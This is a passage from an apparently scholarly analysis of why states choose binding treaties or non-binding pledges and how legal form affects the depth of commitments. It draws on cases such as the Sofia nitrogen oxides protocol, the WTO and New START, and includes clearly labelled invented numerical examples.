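Koremenos (2016), in *The Continent of International Law*, found that only about half of a random sample of agreements registered with the United Nations had provisions for resolving disputes. The share was less than a third among environmental agreements and about twice that among human rights agreements. Fear of an international court therefore cannot be the main reason environmental treaties are often shallow. If states fear the consequences of breaching these treaties, they must mostly fear what other governments, their own courts or their own publics will do.

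Some evidence suggests that these informal consequences can be mild. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of violating the ABM treaty by building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The treaty required such radars to be on the edge of the country, and this one was about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The Soviet Union eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. According to Chayes and Chayes, the United States never seriously considered withdrawing from the treaty during the dispute. They conclude that treaty partners tolerate a good deal of non-compliance as long as it does not threaten the basic bargain. A government that expects such tolerance needs less of a safety margin in what it promises.

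Some leaders may even want the penalties for breach to be fairly low. Downs and colleagues argue that politicians know a domestic industry will sometimes reward them more for protection than voters will punish them for it. They therefore agree on trade penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to allow it when the political reward is large. A government can then make a deep promise and plan to break it occasionally, which is the opposite of what the cushion argument predicts.

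Guzman explains why states that do fear breach might still prefer weak enforcement. When a company breaks a contract and pays damages, the other company receives the money, so their only joint loss is legal costs. When a state breaks a treaty and loses reputation, its partner gains little or nothing. Suppose a dispute procedure would lower the chance of breach from 30 to 20 percent but raise the violator's loss from 10 units to 25. The expected joint loss from sanctions would rise from 3 units to 5, so the procedure would be worthwhile only if better compliance benefited the parties by more than 2 units.

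In this account, states can limit their exposure by agreeing to shallow terms, leaving out courts or monitoring, or choosing a nonbinding pledge. The argument therefore depends partly on political demand for binding form, which rules out a pledge. If other governments also insist on serious review, states can reduce the risk only by promising less.

All of this assumes that governments calculate fairly carefully, and they may not. Hyvarinen's *Why legal form matters at international climate negotiations* summarises Jean Galbraith's research on treaty clauses that let states choose whether to accept the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Only a small percentage of states accepted it when they had to opt in, but 80 percent stayed covered when they had to opt out. If states had carefully weighed the risk of a court finding them in breach, the default should have mattered much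 less. Some of the gap may be rational, since opting out in public can look suspicious. A government may also think harder about an expensive emissions target than about a dispute clause it never expects to use. Still, the result suggests that exposure to legal challenge is not always negotiators' main concern.

### Reservations and exit clauses

If a state can exempt itself from a rule or leave the treaty, it should be able to accept deeper obligations. Reservations help only partly, because a state has to make them when it joins. They suit costs that it can already see, such as a conflict with an existing domestic law, but not the unforeseeable costs that the cushion guards against. Also, when many states make reservations to the same demanding rule, the treaty requires much less in practice than its text suggests.

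Exit clauses are a better response to uncertainty because they let a government wait to see how things turn out. Canada promised under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty with binding targets, that its emissions over 2008 to 2012 would average 6 percent below their 1990 level. When it became clear that Canada would miss the target by a wide margin, the government gave notice of withdrawal in December 2011. The withdrawal took effect a year later, just before the target period ended. Canada suffered some political damage but avoided being found in breach of its target.

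The same clause makes everyone else's promises less reliable. A country might close factories or destroy weapons because its partners have promised to do the same, and those partners could leave a few months later. If negotiators respond by asking for less, an exit clause could make a treaty shallower. Long notice periods protect the remaining members better, but they make exit less useful to a government in trouble. So exit clauses probably work best as a substitute for shallow commitments when each state's measures are worthwhile even if others leave, or when it can reverse them quickly.

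### What a shallow treaty can still do

A treaty that is shallow at signing can become deeper without any change in its text, because what a state would do without the treaty can change. Suppose a state expects to keep 100 missiles and accepts a limit of 110. The limit requires nothing of it. But suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a later, more hostile government would want 160. The limit would require that government to forgo 50, so the treaty's expected depth at signing is 10 missiles. Similarly, most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had no nuclear weapons programme to give up when they joined, but a later government that wants the bomb has to break or leave the treaty.

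A shallow treaty can prevent such backsliding only if it is hard to leave and is still in force when a government is tempted. The Moscow Treaty was poorly designed for this because it allowed withdrawal on short notice and expired on the day of the deadline for meeting its ceiling. An indefinite treaty with the same ceiling and a year's notice for withdrawal would have required no more of either country in 2002 and would have protected better against a later build-up.

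Another defence of shallow treaties, from Chayes and Chayes, is that states can start with low obligations and raise them as they gain experience. In 1979, European and North American governments agreed to cooperate on cross-border air pollution without committing to specific cuts. In 1985 some of them accepted a protocol to reduce sulphur emissions by 30 percent, and in 1988 another protocol limited nitrogen oxides. The ozone treaties followed a similar path.

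Other shallow treaties have stayed shallow. Mediterranean states adopted a convention against pollution in 1976 and added several protocols, including one on pollution from land in 1980 that left the standards and timetables for later. Downs and colleagues call this programme an embarrassing failure. They say that its members reached consensus by removing any meaningful limits on dumping and provided no way to enforce what was left, and that pollution kept increasing.

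Even in the successful cases, it is hard to tell how much the early treaties contributed. The sulphur and ozone rules may have become stricter because scientists learned more and substitutes became cheaper, and governments might have negotiated the later rules without the earlier ones. But a standing forum with regular meetings and shared data probably helped governments act faster when conditions changed. A weak treaty can also relieve the political pressure for a stronger one, especially if governments present its signature as the solution. If the original treaty set a date for considering stricter rules, campaigners would have a reason to keep up the pressure, though any state with a veto could still block those rules.

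## Why non-binding pledges can ask for more

If governments promise less in a treaty because they fear breaching it, they should be willing to promise more in a pledge. With a pledge, they can announce the results they hope for rather than ones they are nearly sure of reaching. They can also let others inspect their records more closely, because a poor record would not put them in breach of international law. But officials may work less hard to keep a promise that has no legal force, so a pledge achieves more than a treaty only if the higher target outweighs the weaker effort.

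Bodansky thinks that making an agreement legally binding lowers its ambition when states worry more about locking themselves into burdensome commitments than about other states failing to comply. Non-binding pledges can also attract more participants. He suggests that far fewer countries would have offered emissions targets under the 2009 Copenhagen Accord on climate if the targets had been legally binding.

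### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. A state is about to promise to cut its emissions by *q* percent, but it does not yet know how large a cut will be feasible. The largest feasible cut is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 40 percent. For each percentage point it promises, the state gains *v* units of benefit, such as praise at home or matching promises from other states. It loses *k* units for each point by which it expects to fall short.

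The state falls short only if the feasible cut is smaller than *q*. The chance of this is *q*/40, and the average shortfall when it happens is *q*/2, so the expected shortfall is *q*²/80. The state therefore chooses *q* to maximize *vq* − *kq*²/80, which gives *q* = 40*v*/*k*, capped at 40.

Suppose a state loses twice as much from a shortfall under a treaty as from the same shortfall under a pledge. Suppose also that it cuts as much as it can, but no more than it promised.

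| | Gain per point (*v*) | Cost per point short (*k*) | Promise | Chance of meeting it | Average cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1 | 4 | 10% | 75% | 8.75% |
| Pledge | 1 | 2 | 20% | 50% | 15% |
| Pledge that earns half the credit | 0.5 | 2 | 10% | 75% | 8.75% |

The treaty has the better compliance record, but with equal effort the ordinary pledge produces a much larger average cut, 15 percent compared with 8.75 percent. If officials try less hard under the pledge, its average cut will be smaller, but it will still exceed the treaty's as long as the state delivers more than about 58 percent of the 15 percent cut.

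The last row shows that this advantage can easily disappear, because the size of the promise depends only on the ratio of *v* to *k*. If voters and other governments discount a pledge as heavily as the state discounts the risk of breaking it, the state promises no more than it would in a treaty. The result also assumes that the state stops cutting once it has kept its promise. A state that always cut as much as it could would average 20 percent under either form, whatever its target.

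### Speed, revision and secrecy

Governments also choose pledges for reasons other than the fear of breach. The political scientist Charles Lipson argued in 1991 that informal agreements are quicker to conclude than treaties and easier to revise and keep quiet. The Cuban missile crisis ended with such an agreement in October 1962. In letters exchanged over a few days, the Soviet Union agreed to remove its missiles from Cuba and the United States promised not to invade it. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, privately told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would also leave Turkey.

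This was a deep agreement, because the Soviet Union had only just installed the missiles and was unlikely to remove them otherwise. The two governments had no time to negotiate a treaty, and the part about Turkey was too embarrassing for Washington to publish. But, as with the Moscow Treaty, neither government doubted that it could comply, so the deal is not evidence for the compliance cushion.

Easy revision can encourage ambition when nobody knows what a policy will cost, because a government can set a high target and correct it later. But it can also lower the target as soon as the policy hurts. Secrecy also has drawbacks. In the early 1950s, West European governments helped the United States restrict exports to the Soviet bloc, but they insisted on keeping their help secret because the restrictions were unpopular at home. Congress, unaware of how much these governments were helping, passed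 a law in 1951 to cut off aid to allies that did not take part.

### Why presidents like pledges

American presidents have a further reason to prefer pledges: they do not need the approval of Congress. A treaty in the US constitutional sense needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. According to *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023), President Clinton sent the Senate about 23 such treaties a year and President Obama about five. When members of Congress asked John Kerry, then secretary of state, why the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was not a treaty, he replied that "you can't pass a treaty anymore".

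Presidents can also make binding executive agreements without the Senate's consent, but most of these rest on a statute or an earlier treaty. Most commentators think that agreements resting on the president's own constitutional powers can cover only a limited range of subjects, whereas the executive branch maintains that it can make non-binding pledges on practically any topic. Bradley and colleagues built two databases that together contain more than 3,000 US pledges, partly by filing freedom of information requests with over twenty agencies. Officials and experts in many other countries told them of a similar shift away from binding agreements.

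A pledge can ask for more than a treaty because it doesn't need the Senate's approval, so 34 senators can't block terms they consider too demanding. But the president still needs Congress for anything that requires new laws or money, so some of the opposition is only postponed. A president who chooses a pledge to avoid the Senate may not be worried about breaching a treaty, so the growing number of pledges is weak evidence for the compliance cushion.

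Until 2023, the US executive branch could usually make non-binding pledges without telling Congress. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required the State Department to report binding agreements that had not gone to the Senate, but it did not cover pledges. In December 2022 Congress extended the law to important pledges, effective 19 September 2023, and the State Department (2023) issued an implementing rule that October. Each month the department must now send Congress the texts of new "qualifying non-binding instruments" and explain the legal authority for each. It must also publish most of them within 120 days of their taking effect.

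According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), a pledge qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on US foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee requests it in writing. In April 2025 a senator made such a request for the text of arrangements with El Salvador for detaining people the United States had removed, and the State Department submitted the text. The law exempts pledges made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, and these may be a large share of the total.

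The new law requires disclosure, but presidents still do not need anyone's approval to make a pledge. The State Department has justified every pledge it has published with the same general statement about the president's power to conduct diplomacy. The department reported 311 agreements and pledges between October 2023 and March 2025, 90 of them late, according to *International Commitments* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The law professor Duncan Hollis counts 88 pledges among the 311. He thinks disclosure has become worse since then (*GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice*, 2026). The publisher of *Lawfare*, an online publication on national security law, has sued the department over late and missing texts, and in August 2026 a federal court let the case go ahead.

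Publicity could make pledges either deeper or shallower. If Congress and journalists can read a promise, breaking it is more embarrassing, which gives a president reason to promise less. But a public promise also earns more credit with voters and other governments. In the invented example, both *k* and *v* rise, and the promise grows only if *v* rises by a larger proportion than *k*.

### Nitrogen oxides: a treaty and a pledge in the same week

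A 1988 meeting in Sofia offers an unusually close comparison of binding and non-binding commitments. Members of the 1979 convention on cross-border air pollution met there to sign a protocol on nitrogen oxides, pollutants from vehicles and power stations that contribute to acid rain. The protocol required its parties to bring emissions back to 1987 levels by the end of 1994. They also had to apply emission standards and, by 1996, adopt policies based on "critical loads", the amounts of pollution that the environment can tolerate.

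On 31 October, the day before the signing, twelve West European countries signed a separate declaration with no legal force. They pledged to cut their emissions by about 30 percent by 1998, measured from any year between 1980 and 1986. The same twelve also signed the protocol, which legally bound them only to a freeze.

Britain signed only the protocol. A junior environment minister, Virginia Bottomley, explained why in a written answer recorded in Hansard (1988), the official report of Parliament. The draft declaration had promised cuts of "at least 30 per cent", but a last-minute change made this "in the order of 30 per cent" and gave the signatories an extra year to choose from as their baseline. Bottomley complained that it was now unclear what they meant to do, whereas the protocol was specific. She was defending her government's refusal to sign the declaration, but the late change does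 suggest that the twelve signatories were nervous about missing even a non-binding target, and that governments build some safety margin into pledges as well as treaties.

By 1994, 19 of the 25 parties to the protocol had met the freeze, and their combined emissions were 9 percent below the 1987 level, according to InforMEA, a United Nations information service on environmental treaties. The protocol was not the only cause of this decline. The Union of International Associations, which compiles reference works on international organisations and problems, reports a fall of 15 percent across Europe, including countries outside the protocol. Eight members of the convention had cut their emissions by more than 25 percent, but seven were former communist countries, where much heavy industry had collapsed.

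None of those seven had signed the declaration, so at most one of its twelve signatories had cut emissions by more than 25 percent. By 1994, then, the larger promise had not yet produced a 30 percent cut in most of the countries that made it. The signatories still had four years left, and some could choose a base year that made their cut look larger, so the 1994 figures don't show whether they went on to meet the target.

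The twelve also may not have needed a pledge to go this far. Unlike the declaration, the protocol had to suit the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain as well. The twelve might have accepted a binding 30 percent cut if they had negotiated by themselves.

Many of them had already done so for sulphur. Ten governments formed a "30 percent club" in 1984 and pledged to cut their sulphur emissions. Their pledge became the binding 1985 sulphur protocol, which kept the 30 percent figure as the minimum cut required by 1993 (UN Economic Commission for Europe, 2000). Sulphur may have been the easier case, because a larger share of it came from power stations and factories and less from millions of cars.

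### The North Sea declarations

Eight countries around the North Sea made even larger pledges at a series of ministerial conferences. They already had binding treaties on dumping at sea and on pollution from land, but the commissions that ran these treaties included other governments and usually decided by consensus. In London in 1987, the ministers pledged to cut the nitrogen and phosphorus flowing into vulnerable areas by about 50 percent between 1985 and 1995. They set a similar target for toxic substances carried by rivers. At The Hague in 1990, they applied the 50 percent target to a list of chemicals and raised it to 70 percent for dioxins, mercury, cadmium and lead.

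Most of the countries met the phosphorus target or came close, but nitrogen fell by only about a quarter. Much of the phosphorus came from detergents and sewage, and governments could already reduce both fairly cheaply. Much of the nitrogen came from farms, and few governments wanted to confront farmers.

Some of these cuts would have happened without the declarations. Several governments had begun to restrict phosphates in detergents before 1987. Algal blooms and the deaths of thousands of seals in 1988 created strong public pressure to clean up the sea. In 1991 the European Community adopted binding directives on urban waste water and on nitrates from farms, so most of the eight countries were soon legally required to do much of what they had pledged.

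Still, the declarations probably set the direction. A treaty negotiated in 1987 would have been very unlikely to include a 50 percent cut in nitrogen, given how badly the countries missed that target. If fear of breach had led ministers to promise only 25 percent, they would have had an excellent compliance record, but farm ministries would have had less reason to try for more. The cuts they made suggest, however, that the higher target had only a limited effect.

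### Dolphins and the tuna trade

The North Sea conferences relied mainly on countries' own reports, but a pledge to limit dolphin deaths had much stricter review. In the eastern Pacific, schools of large tuna often swim beneath dolphins, and crews used to catch the tuna by setting nets around both. In 1992, ten governments with an interest in the fishery met in La Jolla, California, and agreed on non-binding limits on the number of dolphins killed. The limit was 19,500 in 1993 and would drop in steps to below 5,000 in 1999.

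Few treaties have measures as intrusive as these. Every large vessel had to carry an observer, and each vessel received its own share of the overall limit. A panel that included governments, environmental groups and the fishing industry examined reported violations.

Dolphin deaths fell from about 15,500 in 1992 to about 3,600 in 1993, already below the limit for 1999. The overall limit for 1993 was shallow relative to conduct at signing, because it was higher than the number killed the year before. The observers and the individual vessel limits probably mattered more. A captain who killed too many dolphins could lose the right to fish around them for the rest of the year, whatever other boats did.

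But dolphin deaths had started falling well before the agreement, from about 130,000 in 1986 to about 27,000 in 1991. American law barred imports of tuna from fleets that killed too many dolphins, and in 1990 the largest US canning companies stopped buying tuna caught by netting dolphins. Mexico, which had one of the biggest fleets, challenged the import ban under GATT and won before a panel in 1991, but GATT's members never adopted the panel's report. The governments at La Jolla therefore had a commercial reason to reduce the killing and let outsiders verify it. Without that pressure, they might not have accepted the limits or the observers.

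In 1998, after the United States had offered to reopen its market to tuna from participating countries, governments turned the programme into a treaty. They kept the observers, the vessel limits, the review panel and the annual ceiling of 5,000 deaths. This fits poorly with the idea that states tolerate close inspection only when an agreement is non-binding.

### Helsinki and its review meetings

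The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 is the best-known example of a demanding non-binding pledge. Thirty-five states, including the Soviet Union and the United States, signed it, and its text made it ineligible for registration with the United Nations as a treaty. The Soviet Union wanted the other signatories to accept Europe's post-war borders. In return, it promised to respect human rights and make it easier for families to reunite across the East–West divide.

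It is less clear that the Final Act asked for more than a treaty would have. In 1973 the Soviet Union ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that protects freedom of expression and the right to leave one's country. The Final Act went further on some practical matters, such as visits between relatives, but many of its human rights promises repeated what the Soviet government had already accepted in law.

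The larger difference was in how compliance was reviewed. Under the Covenant, a committee of experts examined reports that governments wrote about themselves. The Helsinki states held follow-up meetings in Belgrade, Madrid and Vienna, where diplomats could criticise other governments' conduct in front of the press. Dissidents in Moscow formed a group in 1976 to monitor whether their government was keeping its promises, and the Czechoslovak movement Charter 77 cited both the Final Act and the Covenant. Bodansky counts the Final Act among the most successful human rights instruments and credits the review conferences for its success.

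That success is hard to see in the Soviet government's actions during the first ten years. The police arrested Yuri Orlov, the founder of the Moscow group, in 1977, and the group had to disband in 1982. About 51,000 Jews left the Soviet Union in 1979, but fewer than 1,000 did in 1984, although the government's promises had not changed. Emigration rose again only after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power and began to change Soviet policy, which he did for many reasons. The Final Act probably helped the opposition movements that took power in Eastern Europe in 1989, but nobody can say how much longer the old governments would have lasted without it.

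The pledges became more demanding as politics changed. In the Copenhagen Document of June 1990, all 35 states promised free elections by secret ballot, a clear separation between the state and political parties, and access for foreign election observers. This was far more detailed than the Covenant's article on elections. But most of the communist governments had fallen by then, and several of their successors had already held free elections. The document required little of those countries at the time, though it gave later critics a precise standard against governments that backslid. It required more of the Soviet Union, which had been a one-party state by law until that March.

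In Moscow in 1991, the participating states went further and agreed that a group of them could send experts to investigate a country's human rights record, in some circumstances without that country's consent.

### Whether pledges really get closer review

The Moscow procedure is consistent with a suggestion by Patrick Széll, a British government lawyer who worked on environmental treaties, that states accept closer scrutiny when their obligations are lighter. The political scientist Beth Simmons suggested the same about non-binding obligations. Scrutiny and legal force both make the consequences of failure worse, so a government that wants to limit its risk may accept more of one if there is less of the other. Members of the Financial Action Task Force, for example, inspect one another's controls on money laundering against non-binding standards.

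Széll's version is not much help to someone who wants a deep pledge, because if states accept scrutiny when their obligations are light, they should accept less of it when they pledge to do a great deal. Simmons's version is more promising, but if negotiators use the room gained by dropping legal force for stricter review, less is left for ambition. In the invented example, a pledge reduces the penalty for each point of shortfall from 4 to 2. If negotiators then add strict review that raises the penalty to 3, the state will promise about 13 percent instead of 20, and its average cut will be about 11 percent instead of 15. That is still better than the treaty, but the review has removed part of the extra ambition. Review could make up for this loss if it also made officials try harder or convinced other states to promise more.

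In Raustiala's own survey of agreements, deep pledges were rare, and pledges with strong review were rarer still. He treats cases such as the Basel Committee's rules for banks as exceptions. If removing legal force regularly freed governments to promise more and accept inspection, there should be many more such agreements. Downs also found that deeper environmental agreements tended to have stronger enforcement, which makes it unlikely that states generally trade depth for enforcement.

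Counting pledges cannot settle whether they ask for more than treaties, because the relevant comparison is with what the same states would have accepted in a treaty on the same subject. Governments use pledges for many minor matters, so the average pledge looks shallow even if a few allow unusual ambition. Some of the most successful pledges also drop out of the count because they are later made binding. The sulphur pledge became a protocol in 1985 and the dolphin agreement became a treaty in 1998, so a later survey could record both as binding.

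But dropping legal force was only one reason these pledges were deep. The North Sea ministers faced an alarmed public, the tuna fleets had lost their largest market, and the Soviet Union wanted recognition of Europe's borders. Non-binding pledges made it easier for governments to respond to these pressures before they knew what they could deliver. Once they knew, binding commitments were less risky. By 1998 the tuna fleets had kept annual dolphin deaths below 5,000 for five years, so a binding limit at that level carried little risk of breach.

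## When legal force and demanding obligations go together

Governments made their sulphur and dolphin pledges binding after learning that they could keep them. In other cases, states may accept a deep commitment only because it legally binds everyone. Carrying out such a commitment is expensive, and a state that does so while its partners cheat can end up worse off than with no agreement, as when a country scraps its missiles but its rival has hidden some. If states face harsher consequences for breaking a treaty than for breaking a pledge, each can rely more on the others and so has reason to promise more.

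On this view, fear of the consequences of breach makes a government cautious about its own promises, but it also makes other governments' promises valuable. Guzman compares agreements between states to contracts between companies, which normally want their contracts to be enforceable. A government might want flexibility in its own commitments, but it wants its partner's to be firm, and a non-binding pledge makes both more flexible. He therefore finds it implausible that states choose pledges for their flexibility, since they could instead write a treaty with an escape clause or a short notice period for withdrawal.

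Guzman is also sceptical that states avoid firm commitments because they dislike risk, since a state makes so many agreements that a loss on one should matter little overall. Koremenos reports that 500 agreements entered into force worldwide in 2013 alone. But a minister who misses a famous climate target cannot make up for it with successful aviation agreements, so governments may still be cautious about the few promises that voters notice.

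Heavier penalties for breach are worthwhile only if they improve compliance enough. In one example from Guzman, a dispute procedure leaves two countries worse off if it raises the chance of compliance from 50 to 60 percent, but better off if it raises it to 70 percent.

The same reasoning can favour weaker terms. In a second example, the best terms would bring two countries 100 units, but with a 50 percent chance of a breach that would lose them 30, so the expected value is 85. Weaker terms would bring 95 units with only a 10 percent chance of that loss, for an expected value of 92. Guzman's theory therefore does not predict in general whether legal force makes agreements deeper, because that depends on how much legal force changes behaviour.

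### How much credibility a treaty has to add

The invented example of emissions promises gives a rough idea of how large the change has to be. In that example, a state promises a cut of 40*v*/*k* percent, where *v* is its gain for each point promised and *k* is its loss for each point of expected shortfall. With *v* = 1 and *k* = 2, it promises 20 percent. A treaty doubles *k* to 4, so the state promises 10*v* percent. Legal force therefore leads to a larger promise only if it also more than doubles *v*.

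A state gains partly from its partner's promise in return, which is worth little if the partner is unlikely to deliver. Suppose this is the only gain, the partner matches each point the state promises, and each matching point is worth 3 units to the state if the partner delivers it. Then *v* is 3 times the probability that the partner delivers.

| | Chance that the partner delivers | Gain per point (*v*) | Cost per point short (*k*) | Promise |
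|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | 1 in 3 | 1 | 2 | 20% |
| Treaty, slightly more credible | 1 in 2 | 1.5 | 4 | 15% |
| Treaty, twice as credible | 2 in 3 | 2 | 4 | 20% |
| Treaty, highly credible | 9 in 10 | 2.7 | 4 | 27% |

The treaty is deeper if the state fears the other side's cheating more than its own failure. No treaty could double the reliability of a partner that would keep a pledge more than half the time, so in this example legal force deepens promises only between states that distrust each other. The credibility argument is also stronger where governments control their own performance, because a state that is sure to deliver need not worry about falling short. Both conditions fit agreements on missiles better than agreements on emissions.

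### Abbott and Snidal's four conditions

In 2000, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal defined "hard" law as precise, binding rules that third parties can interpret and apply, so their argument is about precision and review as well as legal force. They expected states to choose hard law when cheating would bring large gains, when breaches are hard to detect, when committed states want to distinguish themselves from others, and when executives want to bind their domestic rivals.

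Countries often have much to gain from cheating in trade, because they can protect their own industries while their partners keep tariffs low. Countries that agree on a technical standard usually have little reason to depart from it. Koremenos similarly expects states to set up central punishment where they are tempted to cheat, but not where they only have to choose between standards.

If other states discover only one breach in four, the penalty has to be four times as large to deter as well as it would if they discovered every breach. Legal force can raise the penalty, but states seem to put more effort into discovering breaches. In Koremenos's random sample of treaties, 63 percent of disarmament agreements formally involve international organisations in monitoring, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements. Almost half of the economic and human rights agreements have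 formal punishment provisions, but far fewer security agreements do.

A hard commitment can separate sincere states from insincere ones because a state that intends to cheat has more to lose by making it. Abbott and Snidal gave the European Union and NATO as examples of clubs of committed states. But this works only if insincere members expect to be penalized for breaking the rules, and many human rights treaties are easy to join. In Koremenos's sample, 32 percent of human rights agreements had reservations attached when they entered into force, compared with 1 percent of economic agreements. Some of these reservations no doubt reflect genuine conflicts with domestic law, but a state that joins a treaty and exempts itself from the difficult parts reveals little about its intentions.

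An executive that can make treaties with little interference can use them to restrict legislatures, agencies and later governments. *Locking in Democracy* compares international commitments to constitutions, whose drafters also limit what future politicians can do. Mexico's government wanted the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) of 1994 partly to make its market reforms hard to reverse. After a currency crisis, Mexico raised tariffs on clothing, shoes and leather goods from many countries to 35 percent in 1995, but not on those from the United States or Canada. GATT rules allowed the increases, while NAFTA prohibited them for goods from its members. But Mexico also had other reasons not to offend the United States, which was its largest customer and had just arranged an emergency loan.

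### Who benefits at home

Raustiala uses domestic politics to explain why legal force and depth sometimes rise together. He argues that they do when the people who gain from an agreement are concentrated, organised and directly hurt by breaches. A steel exporter, for example, soon notices when a foreign government raises tariffs, can calculate the loss and probably already employs lobbyists. Such a company wants demanding rules and a way to enforce them.

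An agreement can be legally binding but shallow when its benefits are diffuse. Millions of people may each gain a little from cleaner air, but few lose enough from a breach to study a treaty's terms. Campaigners can still win a binding agreement on their behalf, and governments that dislike the cost can keep it shallow. Guzman adds that groups pressing for an agreement typically want a treaty, so a government may choose a non-binding pledge as a compromise between them and their opponents.

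Two agreements from the 1990s fit Raustiala's explanation fairly well. Drug, film and software companies wanted stronger patents and copyrights abroad, and the WTO's intellectual property agreement gave them detailed rules backed by trade retaliation. Guzman notes that these rules required substantial changes in most developing countries but were largely consistent with existing American and European law. In 1998 the International Labour Organization (ILO) adopted a declaration against forced labour, child labour and discrimination and for the right to organise. The ILO provided no way to enforce it beyond some monitoring.

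But workers are organised too, and many trade unions wanted sanctions against countries that violated labour rights. Developing countries refused because they suspected rich countries would use the sanctions to block their exports. The drug and software companies succeeded partly because governments with large markets supported them. Concentrated benefits therefore help to produce a deep treaty, but those who would gain from it also have to overcome the industries and governments that would lose.

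### Trade: exclusion and retaliation

The agreements that created the WTO went well beyond GATT. They covered services, intellectual property and farm subsidies, and rich countries agreed to cut their average industrial tariff from 6.3 to 3.8 percent. Because the GATT rules were already binding, legal force alone cannot explain these deeper commitments.

The ability to exclude outsiders probably mattered more. Governments had to accept almost all of the new agreements as a package. The United States and the European Community withdrew from the old GATT, so a country that rejected the package would have lost its guaranteed access to their markets. Many developing countries disliked the intellectual property rules but accepted them because losing that access would have been worse.

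Stronger enforcement also made the deeper rules more credible. Trade penalties are relatively easy for governments to use. Guzman points out that retaliating with tariffs may win a government political support at home, even though its citizens are worse off. WTO rules also keep the penalty modest. Retaliation cannot exceed the continuing harm and must stop when the violation stops, and the violator owes no compensation for past harm.

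In March 2002, for example, the United States imposed tariffs of up to 30 percent on steel, relying on a WTO clause that allows temporary protection from surges in imports. The WTO's appeals body ruled in November 2003 that the tariffs did not meet the conditions of that clause. The European Union threatened to retaliate against about $2.2 billion of American exports, which led President Bush to lift the tariffs in December. By then, American steelmakers had received about twenty months of protection, and the United States did not have to compensate foreign exporters.

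Some scholars worried that the WTO's rules had become too demanding for its members' domestic politics. Judith Goldstein and Lisa Martin warned in 2000 that when rules are precise and enforceable, threatened industries can see exactly what they stand to lose, which makes it easier for them to organise against a deal. Governments may also resist the whole system if they cannot temporarily ignore a ruling when complying would be politically damaging.

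The later dispute over the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeals court, gives this worry some support. American officials complained for years that the court was creating obligations that members had never negotiated. They particularly disliked its rulings against "zeroing", a method of calculating duties on unfairly cheap imports that tends to raise them. WTO members had given up their individual vetoes over dispute reports, and correcting a ruling was very difficult because changing the rules normally takes consensus. But appointing judges also takes consensus, so any member could still block appointments to the court.

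The United States has now used that veto to block the selection process 100 times, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. Governments still bring disputes. On 24 November 2026, members considered Brazil's request for a panel on additional American duties, as described in the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The rules are as legally binding as before, even though losing governments can stall rulings. Since 2020, a group including the European Union and China has used arbitration to hear appeals among its members. Abbott and Snidal predicted this kind of sorting, although the United States has not joined the group.

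The WTO's rules were legally binding, so its judges could apply them. But organised exporters and the threat of losing market access did more to make the rules demanding than their legal form did. The rules became less reliable when a powerful member disabled part of the enforcement system.

### Nuclear arms: inspections between rivals

The INF Treaty of 1987 is better evidence for the credibility argument. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Each government had strong reasons to fear that the other would cheat but could easily control its own compliance. Inspectors visited bases, watched missiles being destroyed and were stationed permanently outside one factory in each country. Banning a whole class of missiles also made verification easier, because even one missile of that class found after the deadline was a violation.

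Legal force did not prevent later cheating. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a prohibited cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the dispute ended with the American withdrawal in 2019. The treaty's regular inspections of each side's former missile sites had ended in 2001, after thirteen years, though intelligence agencies could still detect suspicious tests.

The two countries had also made very large cuts without a treaty. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from overseas bases and ships. Mikhail Gorbachev responded the next month with similar promises, and together the pledges covered thousands of weapons. The Soviet Union was collapsing, and both governments wanted to secure the weapons quickly, whether or not the other side kept all its promises. Neither pledge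 provided for inspections, and American officials later doubted that Russia had fully carried out its pledge.

This fits the credibility argument better than it might seem. Legal force should matter less when each side benefits from its own cuts even if the other cheats, and more for long-range weapons, where a hidden advantage could be dangerous.

New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, counting each bomber as one warhead. It also allowed up to 18 inspections a year and required regular exchanges of data. In the first exchange, the United States declared 1,800 warheads and Russia declared 1,537, so the limit demanded little of Russia at first, although it would have prevented a later build-up. The inspections were more demanding, and legal form helped with them because the treaty gave inspectors a right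 of entry and legal protection while they were in the other country.

New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty but said it would keep to the numerical limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid, then withheld its own data in response. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two governments had already used. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe the limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same. Such a pledge could have preserved the limits, but when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor, neither country had inspected the other's bases for almost six years.

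Verification therefore contributed more than legal force alone, though the treaties made intrusive verification easier to arrange. Raustiala's domestic explanation is less useful here because the benefit, a lower risk of nuclear war, is spread across almost everyone. Military and intelligence agencies watch closely for violations, but they are not obviously equivalent to exporters demanding open markets.

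### Ozone: how a shallow treaty became deeper

The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed governments to cooperate on protecting the ozone layer but required no specific cuts in the chemicals that damage it. The Montreal Protocol followed two years later. It required rich countries to halve their production and consumption of five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase out these chemicals by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for rich countries to the start of 1996. Countries have since eliminated about 99 percent of the ozone-depleting substances the protocol covers.

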